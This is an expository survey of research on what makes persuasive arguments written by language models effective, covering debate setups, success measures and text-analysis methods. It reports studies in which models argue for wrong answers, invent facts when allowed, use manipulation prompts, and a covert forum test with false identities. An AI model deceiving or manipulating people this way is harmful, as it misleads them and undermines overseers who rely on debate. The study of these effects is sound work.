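# Which Textual Features Make Persuasive Strategies Written by Language Models Effective

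## Strategies, arguments and audiences

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them, while they remain free to refuse. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) trace a similar definition to the communication scholar O'Keefe in *Must Read*, a survey of research on computers and persuasion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now persuade in writing, and many experiments measure how well they do it. Some researchers study the narrower question of which properties of the text make it persuasive. Candidates include the number of facts, length, confident wording and emotional appeals. Below, the persuader is the model or person trying to change a view, and the receiver is the person or model who holds that view.

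A strategy prompt is an instruction that tells a model how to argue. One example is "You use data to help your argument", a starting prompt in DebateQD. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) introduced DebateQD as a method for evolving debate strategies automatically. The model receives the strategy prompt inside a longer template, which also contains a short story, a question about the story, the answer the model has to defend, the opponent's answer and the debate so far. The template limits each reply to 150 words.

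Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turns back, and the model has to argue that he is short of fuel. It might write: "The captain checks the fuel gauge four times in the last chapter and mentions the storm only once. By the final reading the tank is below a third. Fuel alone completely explains his decision." This is the argument text, the part the audience reads.

The prompt has seven words, names one technique and makes no factual claim. The argument has 34 words in three sentences and makes three claims that anyone with the story could check. Its last sentence also contains a maximizer (a word such as "completely" that marks the extreme of a scale), although the prompt didn't ask for one. If the argument wins, the reason may be its figures, its confident ending or neither, because the story may simply favour that answer.

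Anyone who wants to detect manipulation needs to know which technique made a text persuasive. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) sets out two possibilities for how models argue for false claims. They might rely on untruths, fallacies and emotional pressure, in which case safeguards against those techniques would prevent much of the harm. Or they might arrange true facts skilfully and omit the unhelpful ones, which would be much harder to detect. Style can reveal that a model wrote a text, and *AI Argues Differently* (2025) describes a simple and highly effective classifier for spotting model-written comments in an online forum, but such comments can still be honest. Auditors, who examine how models behave in ordinary use, also need to know which technique was used. So does anyone who treats winning an argument as a sign of being right, since winning through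 length or tone is not evidence that a claim is true.

The research began with human writers. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion with their reasons and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, compared pairs of replies to the same post that used similar vocabulary, only one of which had won a delta. The winning replies used calmer words, gave more links and shared fewer content words with the original post. However, Bozdag and colleagues cite a 2018 study of religious and political debates in which people's prior beliefs often predicted the outcome better than the language did. Once models could write fluent arguments, researchers began to compare them with people. In April 2024 the AI developer Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in which arguments by its model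 Claude 3 Opus shifted opinions about as much as human-written ones. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* tested short live debates and found that GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents unless it had personal data about the participant. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found newer models more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers.

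### Prompt, argument and conversation

Research on persuasive strategies analyses strategy prompts, single arguments and whole conversations. A feature that helps in one kind of text may not help in another.

A model may follow its strategy prompt loosely, or in a way that doesn't show in its argument. DebateQD's starting prompts for emotional appeal include "Your father just died yesterday" and "You are a serial killer". Both give the model a persona without asking for emotional language, and the template then tells the model not to state its role. Only reading the arguments can show whether any emotion reaches the audience. A longer prompt also need not produce a longer argument. If someone expanded a seven-word prompt to 200 words, the reply would still be limited to 150.

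Anthropic's experiment clearly shows the difference between a strategy prompt and the argument a model writes from it. The researchers gave each model four strategy prompts and asked for arguments of about 250 words. One prompt asked for a compelling case that would win over a sceptic. Another cast the model as an expert persuasive writer using a mix of rhetorical appeals, a third asked for logical reasoning, and the last allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. An argument written from the last prompt could still be accurate, because the model was allowed to invent material but not required to. Comparing average results across the four prompts shows which instructions worked better, but a researcher has to analyse the arguments themselves to find out which sentences made them persuasive.

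Language models also use persuasive techniques when the prompt doesn't specify a strategy. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) give the example of a user who says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments and asks for advice. The model replies that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%. Poungpeth and colleagues classify the first statistic as social proof, an appeal to what many other people do or experience, and the second as evidence-based persuasion.

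A conversation has properties that a single message lacks, such as the number of turns and the way each side responds to the other. Tan and colleagues therefore ran their analysis twice, once on the challenger's opening reply and once on everything the challenger wrote in the exchange. Readability distinguished successful challengers from unsuccessful ones over the whole exchange, but not in the opening replies. Successful opening replies used slightly less cheerful vocabulary, but there was no significant difference over the whole exchange. Some back-and-forth was associated with better odds of earning a delta, but after five rounds the challenger had virtually no chance. Part of that decline is probably because people who are easy to convince change their minds early and drop out of the data.

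### Three levels of features

A textual feature is any property of a text that a person or program can count or label. It helps to sort features into three levels, illustrated here with the example of the captain's fuel.

| Level | Typical features | In the fuel argument |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length, sentence length, readability, variety of words, formatting | 34 words in three sentences |
| Rhetorical | Confidence, emotion, moral language, appeals to authority or popularity | One maximizer; no emotional or moral wording |
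| Content | Factual claims, evidence, type of argument | Three checkable claims, two of them about how often something happens |

The levels differ in how much judgement they take to measure. A program can count words exactly and use a dictionary to find emotional or moral vocabulary, though it will miss irony and context. Identifying separate claims takes some understanding of the passage, and checking whether they are true takes access to the facts. Most features that earlier researchers studied in human arguments fit somewhere on this scale. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) lists politeness, sentiment, grammaticality, factuality, relevance to the topic, the structure of the argument, and strategies such as anecdote, testimony and statistics. Aristotle's three appeals also fit, though less neatly, with credibility (ethos) and emotion (pathos) mostly at the rhetorical level and reasoning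 (logos) at the content level.

Categories of persuasive strategy can overlap. "Twelve leading physicians agree" is both a factual claim and an appeal to authority. The larger problem is that features occur together, because a longer text has room for more of everything. In the study by Tan and colleagues, winning opening replies contained more positive words than losing ones, but when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter, the winning replies contained fewer. Truncation is a crude method because it also removes the end of the longer argument, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust raw counts. The researchers claim no causal explanation for any of their findings. Showing that a feature causes success requires changing it while keeping the others constant, which is hard to do with text.

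*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) measured several of these features in the arguments from the Anthropic experiment. Claude 3 Opus wrote more complex sentences than the human writers, used a more varied vocabulary and drew more on moral language. Emotional tone did not differ significantly between the two groups, and they persuaded people about equally well. The extra complexity may have made the model's arguments more persuasive, had no effect, or made them less persuasive while other features compensated. The comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

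### People and model judges

The audience for an argument may be a person or a model judge, a language model that reads competing arguments and picks a side. The two usually give different kinds of response. Anthropic's participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument, so the ratings can show a small shift, such as from 2 to 3, in someone who still disagrees. The judge in DebateQD reads a debate and answers "1" or "2" for the side that seems right. Reedi and colleagues also record the probability that the judge model gives to each answer, which captures some differences of degree, but they still ask the judge who is right, not how far its opinion has moved.

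There is direct evidence that models and people respond differently to arguments. Anthropic tried to replace its human raters with models and found that the models' scores matched human judgements poorly. The researchers suspected that models favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding needed for the task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports agreement between models and people of 0.079 to 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bozdag and colleagues, however, describe one study in which models assessed persuasiveness about as well as human judges did, and another in which models ranked arguments correctly only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They leave open whether strategies catalogued for people work on models in the same way.

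The model's role in the study also matters. Some studies use a model as a substitute for human readers, so any mismatch with human reactions is a measurement error. In a debate with a model judge, the judge is the actual audience, and its preferences are the object of study even if they would look strange in a person.

### Debate before a judge who has not read the text

Much of the evidence on model judges comes from one experimental design, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Researchers use it to study oversight because it imitates the gap that would exist if AI systems came to know more than their supervisors, who would then need a way to get true answers from experts they cannot check.

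Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story, and each defended one answer for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The judge, a person or another model, saw only the question, the answers and the debate. Fiction suits this purpose because judges can almost never guess the answer from what they already know, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains of the same test.

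People chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help and 88% of the time after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where an opponent had also read the story and had a reason to object, but less accurate when a single adviser argued for one answer unopposed.

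The design also gave the judge some protection against fabrication. An automatic tool checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only the verified ones. DebateQD uses the same kind of debate, but the prompts that Reedi and colleagues print for it include no such check. An invented figure looks the same as a real one to that judge unless the opponent points it out.

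## How persuasive success is measured

Researchers have to define success before they can link a textual feature to it. When the receivers are people, they usually record a change of opinion, an answer in a quiz, or an action such as signing a petition. When the receivers are models, they record the probability that a model assigns to a claim, or a judge's verdict. An argument can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a feature that predicts success in an experiment that uses one measure may not predict it in an experiment that uses another.

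### Change in agreement

The usual measure of political persuasion is how far people's ratings move on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used it with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue, discussed the issue with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

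Suppose both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group finishes at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group moved two points without any persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with expert humans, the control group also chatted with a model, but about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

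Researchers report these effects in percentage points, which are easy to misread as the share of people who changed sides. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. In the comparison with expert humans, the models' average effect was about 14 points, yet 48% of the people who initially opposed the model's position ended up supporting it.

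The measured effect also depends on people's initial agreement, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. The models' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues think this limit on how far agreement can rise may explain part of the difference.

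Participants may also report the change they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A later survey helps to check for this. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain the remaining effect. The decline is harder to interpret, because a real change of opinion may have faded or some of the reported change may never have been real. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

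A survey experiment also guarantees that participants receive the persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved another group by 0.36. Forty per cent of the people with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Survey experiments therefore measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place. A feature that works well with paid participants could work badly with people who are free to stop reading if it makes the text demanding to read.

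### Quiz answers

Persuasion can be measured by people's answers to quiz questions instead of their reported opinions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired quiz takers with either a human persuader or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their answer. The study measured compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. Compliance averaged 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders.

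These figures look high partly because someone who ignored the persuader would still score about 50%. A quiz taker who gets 70% of such questions right alone would agree with the persuader on 70% of the questions where it is truthful and 30% of those where it is deceptive, which averages to 50%. The same holds for any level of knowledge, as long as the persuader is equally likely to be truthful or deceptive.

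The overall figure also combines two very different results:

| Persuader argues for | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Most of Claude's lead came from the deceptive questions, perhaps because there was little room for improvement on the truthful ones. A quiz taker who is right 70% of the time would choose a wrong answer 30% of the time without persuasion. Compared with that baseline, a 45.7% compliance rate with deception would be a large effect, even though it is less than half. Liu and colleagues had some participants take the quiz alone to measure the baseline. Claude's influence declined over repeated questions while that of human persuaders did not, so the size of its lead depends partly on the length of the quiz.

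### Signatures and donations

Some experiments measure persuasion by recording what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. Conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

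The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategy prompts. Eight prompts are too few to rule out a relationship, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, these results don't justify assuming that the most convincing prompt will also be the best at getting people to act.

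People can act without changing their minds. Someone who already supported a petition may sign because the model reminded them or made it seem urgent, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on behaviour was concentrated among existing supporters. The actions in these experiments also required little of participants. In the comparison with professional canvassers, for example, they gave away part of a £1 bonus.

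### A model's stated probability

If the receiver is a model, a researcher can ask it for the probability that a claim is true, show it an argument and ask again. This takes seconds and can detect small changes, but the wording of the question or the length of the conversation may also affect the model's answer.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although only one side can win a debate. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves, their estimates started at 64.1% on average. When the prompt also stated that their chances were exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

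The evidence about receivers is indirect, because these models were predicting a verdict on their own performance, not assessing a claim after reading someone else's argument. Still, if a receiver's stated probability rose by ten points over three rounds, the argument might not be the reason. The experiment would need a control in which the receiver reads the same amount of unpersuasive text.

### Win rates in debates

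In a debate before a judge, the basic measure is the win rate. Reedi and colleagues use a formula equivalent to this one:

ω = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ) = aᵢ]

N is the number of debates, qᵢ is the question in debate i, aᵢ is the answer the debater defends, and J(qᵢ) is the answer the judge picks. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A debater who wins 60 debates out of 100 has a win rate of 0.6.

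Each match in DebateQD consists of four debates, in which each strategy defends each answer once as the opening speaker and once as the replying speaker. The strategies swap answers because some answers are easier to defend than others. If a judge picks the true answer 70% of the time whoever argues for it, a debater who always defended that answer would have a win rate of 0.7 without any skill, and the opponent would have 0.3. Averaging their results over both sides gives each debater 0.5. Speaking order can also matter, because the later speaker in a round can respond to what the other has just written, and a model judge may favour a position in the transcript regardless of its content.

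Such an imbalance can be large. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, a jury of models gave the win to the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of 60 debates, although the motions were designed to be balanced. The comparison between models remained reasonably fair because nearly every model argued each side equally often. An analysis of textual features would be more vulnerable, because if opposing speeches contained more criticism or more negative words, those features would appear to help win debates even if they had no effect.

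A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, even when the advocates swap sides. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of model judges in legal cases, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judge model.

A verdict also doesn't record how large a win was. DebateQD instead scores each side by its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the judge model gives that side, and the strategy with the higher total over the four debates wins the match. A strategy that wins most of the debates can therefore lose the match if it loses one badly. Suppose strategy A gets a probability of 0.55 in three debates and 0.05 in the fourth. It wins three of the four verdicts, but its total is about −4.8 and its opponent's is about −2.4, so the opponent wins the match. This happens because logarithms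 penalise a very low probability heavily.

### Elo ratings

When many strategies compete, a table of separate win rates becomes hard to read, and not every pair will have met. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each competitor a single number. If strategy A has rating a and strategy B has rating b, the predicted chance that A beats B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

If A is rated 600 and B is rated 500, the exponent is (500 − 600)/400, or −0.25. A's predicted win rate is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. Ratings of 1,600 and 1,500 give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between the ratings. With a difference of 400 points, the higher-rated side is predicted to win about 91% of the time.

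Reedi and colleagues start every strategy at an Elo rating of 400 and adjust the ratings until the predicted win rates are as close as possible to the observed ones. The starting value is arbitrary and a rating of zero has no special meaning, so percentage gains mean little. For example, they report that strategies from DebateQD averaged 544 points against 412 for a simpler method, a gain of 31.97%. If every rating had started at 1,400, the same debates would have given averages of about 1,544 and 1,412, a gain of 9%. The useful figure is the 132-point gap, which predicts a win rate of 68% if the strategies compete in the same tournament. Percentages do make sense for changes in agreement, where zero means no effect, so Hackenburg and colleagues could reasonably describe GPT-4o as 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message.

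Ratings from different pools of competitors are not comparable, since 600 points among weak strategies may represent less skill than 500 among strong ones. The same problem can arise within a single experiment. In DebateQD, for example, the rating of the strategy prompt "You try to manipulate" rose from 485 to 628 over 15 rounds of evolution, though its wording stayed the same. The rise must come from changes in the competition or from chance. DebateQD deliberately keeps a group of bad strategies and makes them worse, which probably contributed to the rise by giving the others easier wins.

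A single rating also works only if strategies can be ranked from best to worst. If strategy A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results.

### Rated persuasiveness

Researchers can also measure rated persuasiveness by asking people or models how persuasive a text is, without checking whether it changed anyone's mind. An early example for language models is Persuasive-Pairs, a 2024 dataset that pairs short texts with versions a model rewrote to make the language more or less persuasive. Several annotators compared the persuasive language in each pair, and researchers used their ratings to train a model that scores new texts. These scores are useful for studying style, but a text with a high score for persuasive language may not change readers' minds.

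Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested whether models can replace human raters. They used 631 debate speeches, averaging about 600 words, by human experts and older computer systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was "a good opening speech to support the topic". These ratings measure quality, so a rater could give a speech a 5 without moving any closer to its position.

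The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by computers. Qwen-72B gave human speeches about 4, as the human raters did, but gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did. A model judge can therefore be useful for comparing two texts but misleading about how good either one is. All five model judges that Sternlicht and colleagues chose for a further test rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether human audiences would agree.

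Ratings sometimes track real changes of mind. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) compared a model judge's scores with the deltas that users of the ChangeMyView forum award to replies that change their views, and found that replies with a delta tended to score higher. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes two tests of GPT-4o with different results. OpenAI contractors rated its forum-style arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers secretly posted its replies on the forum, it changed minds at about the 98th percentile. The live test, which Linch considers unethical, used accounts with false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so the difference may come from both what the model wrote and how researchers measured success.

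### Instructions to the judge

A judge's preferences may come from its instructions. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, debaters were told that the judge would value specific statistics, named examples and verifiable cases most, then expert testimony, and general examples and unsupported theory least. The judges were not given this ranking, but they were told to ignore style and prioritise specific evidence, such as statistics, named examples and expert testimony. If speeches with more statistics won more of these debates, that would mainly show that the models had followed their instructions.

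Even with detailed instructions, a jury of three models, each used twice, was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen decided not to base their main findings on its decisions.

DebateQD's much shorter judge prompt gives the model's own preferences more influence, which makes it better suited to studying what persuades models. But the short prompt also makes it harder to tell whether the judge responded to evidence, confidence or length. Khan and colleagues' instruction to trust only verified quotations also affects which arguments win.

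| Measure | Audience | What a high score shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement against a control group | People | Opinions moved after the conversation | That the change will last, or would occur in everyday use |
| Quiz compliance | People | Answers followed the persuader more often than chance | That the persuader was truthful |
| Signatures and donations | People | More people acted, or gave more | That anyone changed their mind |
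| Stated probability | Model receiver | The model's reported number rose | That the argument caused the rise, unless there is a control |
| Win rate or log-probability | Usually a model judge | The judge favoured this debater over these opponents | That the answer was true, or that people would agree |
| Elo rating | Usually a model judge | The strategy did well within its pool | Skill in absolute terms, or compared with another pool |
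| Rated persuasiveness | People or models | Raters considered the text persuasive or well made | That it persuaded anyone |

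## How prompts and transcripts are analysed

Researchers turn each text into numbers or labels and compare these with the outcome to find which features are associated with success. The simplest tools count words. Others identify strategies and claims, or examine the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. Most of these tools work on both strategy prompts and transcripts, although word counts provide little information about a seven-word prompt.

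### Word counts and readability

Readability formulas combine the length of sentences with the length of words. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, developed for the US Navy in the 1970s, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Two versions of the argument about the ship's captain get very different grades. "The captain turned back because the tank was almost dry" has 10 words and 13 syllables, so its grade is 3.9 + 15.3 − 15.6, or about 3.7. "The captain abandoned the voyage because the remaining supplies were insufficient" has 11 words and 22 syllables, so its grade is 12.3. The sentences have almost the same number of words, so nearly all of the difference comes from the longer words in the second.

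The second sentence is also vaguer, because it doesn't mention what ran short. The formula ignores meaning, so shuffling the words would leave both scores unchanged. Formatting can also distort the score, because a program may treat a bulleted list without full stops as one very long sentence.

A common measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. For example, pasting the same passage twice halves the ratio without changing the vocabulary.

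### Hedges and intensifiers

Researchers often measure confidence with lists of hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", which weaken a statement, and intensifiers, which strengthen it. Intensifiers range from "very" to maximizers such as "completely". A program counts the listed words and divides by the length of the text. The 34-word argument about fuel has one maximizer, or 2.9 per 100 words. A second would double the rate, so a researcher needs many short arguments to get a stable estimate.

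Word lists also miss context. "It isn't completely clear why he turned back" expresses doubt even though it contains the maximizer "completely", and "there is only one explanation" sounds certain without any intensifier.

### Strategy labels

An appeal to emotion or authority has no fixed vocabulary, so researchers give a language model a list of strategies with definitions and ask which ones a passage uses. This makes it practical to label thousands of transcripts, but the labels are often debatable. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with a person's, using three categories (logic, emotion and credibility) and conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. Cohen's kappa was only 0.33, which would mean agreement on about 60% of passages if 40% agreement were expected by chance. GPT-4 did much better, with a kappa of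 0.80, at judging whether persuasion had succeeded in a different set of conversations written by models.

Random labelling mistakes usually make a strategy's relationship with success look weaker than it is, while systematic mistakes can create a relationship that doesn't exist. For example, the smaller model GPT-4.1-Nano detected mostly emotional appeals in the first three turns of the charity conversations, which consist largely of greetings. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that it may have counted the greetings as emotional appeals. If people who exchange warm greetings are also more likely to donate, this mistake would make emotional appeals seem to work. Hiding the outcome from the labelling model also helps, because the model might otherwise label an argument as more skilful just because it won.

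### Claims and premises

The word "claim" has two meanings in this research. When researchers measure claim density, a claim is any checkable statement. A model splits the text into these statements and counts them. In argument mining, which sorts sentences by their role, a claim is the position the writer defends, and a premise is a reason for it.

The two methods give nearly opposite results for the fuel argument. Argument mining would label the last sentence, "Fuel alone completely explains his decision", as the claim and the first two sentences as premises. The other method counts three checkable statements, all in the first two sentences. Readers therefore need to know which method produced a result about "more claims" to interpret it.

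*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), a set of 57 measures for studying how models rewrite arguments, uses a classifier that labels each sentence as a major claim, a claim, a premise or none of these. The classifier is 77% accurate in English and 65% accurate in German. Because each sentence gets only one label, joining two premises with "and" lowers the premise count by one, even though both premises are still there. This matters for text that models have revised, because merging sentences was the most common change that Llama 3.1 made to the longer essays in the study.

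### Embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The strategy prompts "You use data to help your argument" and "Support the case with statistics" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close. This makes embeddings useful for grouping hundreds of prompts, or for checking whether an automated search keeps finding the same idea in new words.

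Embeddings are less useful for explaining why arguments succeed, because a single similarity score mixes topic, tone and technique. Winning arguments with similar embeddings may just be about the same story.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every word of the text it processes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the receiver has been persuaded.

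Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes to detect the outcome of a conversation, the persuader's strategy and the receiver's personality. They trained them on the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it read invented conversations written by GPT-4o, about 100 per category. They then applied the probes after each turn of other conversations. In the charity conversations, which averaged 20 turns, the outcome was easiest to detect at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would give. In conversations between models, the outcome became clear only in the last turn or two, because the simulated receivers stayed sceptical until the end.

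This adds information about timing, which one label for a whole transcript can't provide. It also suggests that simulated conversations are a poor guide to when people make up their minds. Prompting a model about each turn could provide similar information, but a probe is much faster once the activations are available. The probe's strategy labels were closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than Llama's direct answers were, although GPT-4.1-Nano's labels are a doubtful standard.

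The probes made some mistakes. In one failed conversation, the estimated chance of success fell when the receiver refused to donate but rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. In another, a clarifying question lowered the receiver's estimated agreeableness.

A probe that detects a refusal shows when persuasion failed, but not why. These probes also don't reveal what happened inside the persuader or receiver, because they measure activations in Llama, which only processed a conversation between others. When the receiver is itself a model, researchers could probe its own activations, which would be closer to observing a change of mind. To show that a pattern of activity affects the verdict, they would still have to alter the pattern and see whether the verdict changed.

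### How model arguments differ from human ones

Three recent studies used large inventories of features to compare arguments by models and people. *AI Argues Differently* has the largest inventory, with 301 linguistic features and 27 measures of argument quality. It compared human and model replies to 13,498 ChangeMyView posts on social and political subjects. The human replies were the most and least upvoted for each post, and the model replies came from three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

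With every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, the models' replies scored on average 0.31 higher than human replies for impact and 0.28 higher for engaging positively with other people's arguments. Human replies scored 0.35 higher for referring to others in the discussion and 0.20 higher for type-token ratio. The two groups differed by at least 0.1 on 15 of the 27 quality measures but on only six of the 301 linguistic features.

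Automatic classifiers produced these quality scores. In one pair, a short human comment that cites the economist Keynes scores 0.23 for impact, and a reply by GPT-3.5 about future jobs scores 0.99. The researchers didn't measure success by deltas, because deltas were sparse and unevenly distributed. The researchers also leave open whether people would find the models' arguments more persuasive.

Huber and Niklaus asked models to improve existing arguments, mostly student essays, and compared the texts before and after. The models used longer words and shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average, but they lengthened a set of very short arguments by about 40%. Persuasiveness scores rose, but a model assigned them, so they may reflect a bias in how models score writing.

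The third study, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, introduced a collection of texts called Persuaficial. For the English comparison, they took 1,500 persuasive texts by people from news articles, diplomats' posts and ChangeMyView. Four models then produced four new versions of each: a paraphrase, a subtler version, a more forceful version and a new text based on a short summary. The researchers measured 196 features and calculated an effect size, paired Cohen's d, for each:

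d = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

The difference is the value in the model's text minus the value in the human original. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the model's version has the higher value in about 84% of pairs. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Feature, relative to text length | Paraphrase | Subtler | More forceful | New text from summary |
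|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different content words | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| All content words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Different words, ignoring endings | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Repeated words | −0.75 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

The paraphrase column is the most informative. The model was told to preserve both the meaning and the level of persuasion, yet the effects are large, so much of the difference must come from how the model writes in general. Modzelewski and colleagues do not try to separate features of persuasion from features of model writing. Differences between the columns are better evidence of what a model does when asked for more persuasion. The forceful versions have a larger share of content words than the paraphrases and more comparatives and superlatives, while the subtler versions use "might" more often than the human originals. These comparisons do not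 show that readers responded to the differences.

Findings about the style of model writing also differ. In *AI Argues Differently*, the models' vocabulary is less varied than that of human replies, but in Persuaficial it is more varied. Length may explain part of this difference, because the Persuaficial texts are about as long as the originals (65 to 87 words on average, against 72), whereas the models in *AI Argues Differently* could write much longer replies. The models and instructions also differed. Tone also depends on the task. Models replying to ChangeMyView posts sounded more positive than people, but models revising English essays made them more negative.

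Explanations of why models persuade often start from differences between model and human writing. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher attributes GPT-4's success partly to concrete practical help, such as recommending vegan brands, and suggests that its long words may have made it seem more authoritative. GPT-4 also wrote eight sentences for every two by the human persuaders and agreed with people more often, but listing all these differences doesn't establish which of them made it more persuasive.

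### From correlation to cause

Researchers can easily credit one feature with another's effect. Suppose a researcher collects 400 debate arguments, and those with many factual claims win 60% of the time, while those with few win 40%. Length has no effect, but most of the long arguments also contain many claims, so length could appear to help.

| | Many claims | Few claims | All arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
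| Long | 96 wins in 160 (60%) | 16 wins in 40 (40%) | 112 wins in 200 (56%) |
| Short | 24 wins in 40 (60%) | 64 wins in 160 (40%) | 88 wins in 200 (44%) |

A simple correlation uses only the last column, where long arguments win 12 points more often. A large enough sample can rule out chance as the explanation, but few other explanations. The longer arguments may contain more facts or defend easier answers. In a conversation, causation may even run the other way, since an interested receiver asks more questions and so draws longer replies from the persuader.

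Researchers can rule out differences between cases and prompts by comparing arguments for the same answer to the same question, written from the same strategy prompt. In the example, they also need to adjust for the number of claims, and longer arguments then have no advantage in either column.

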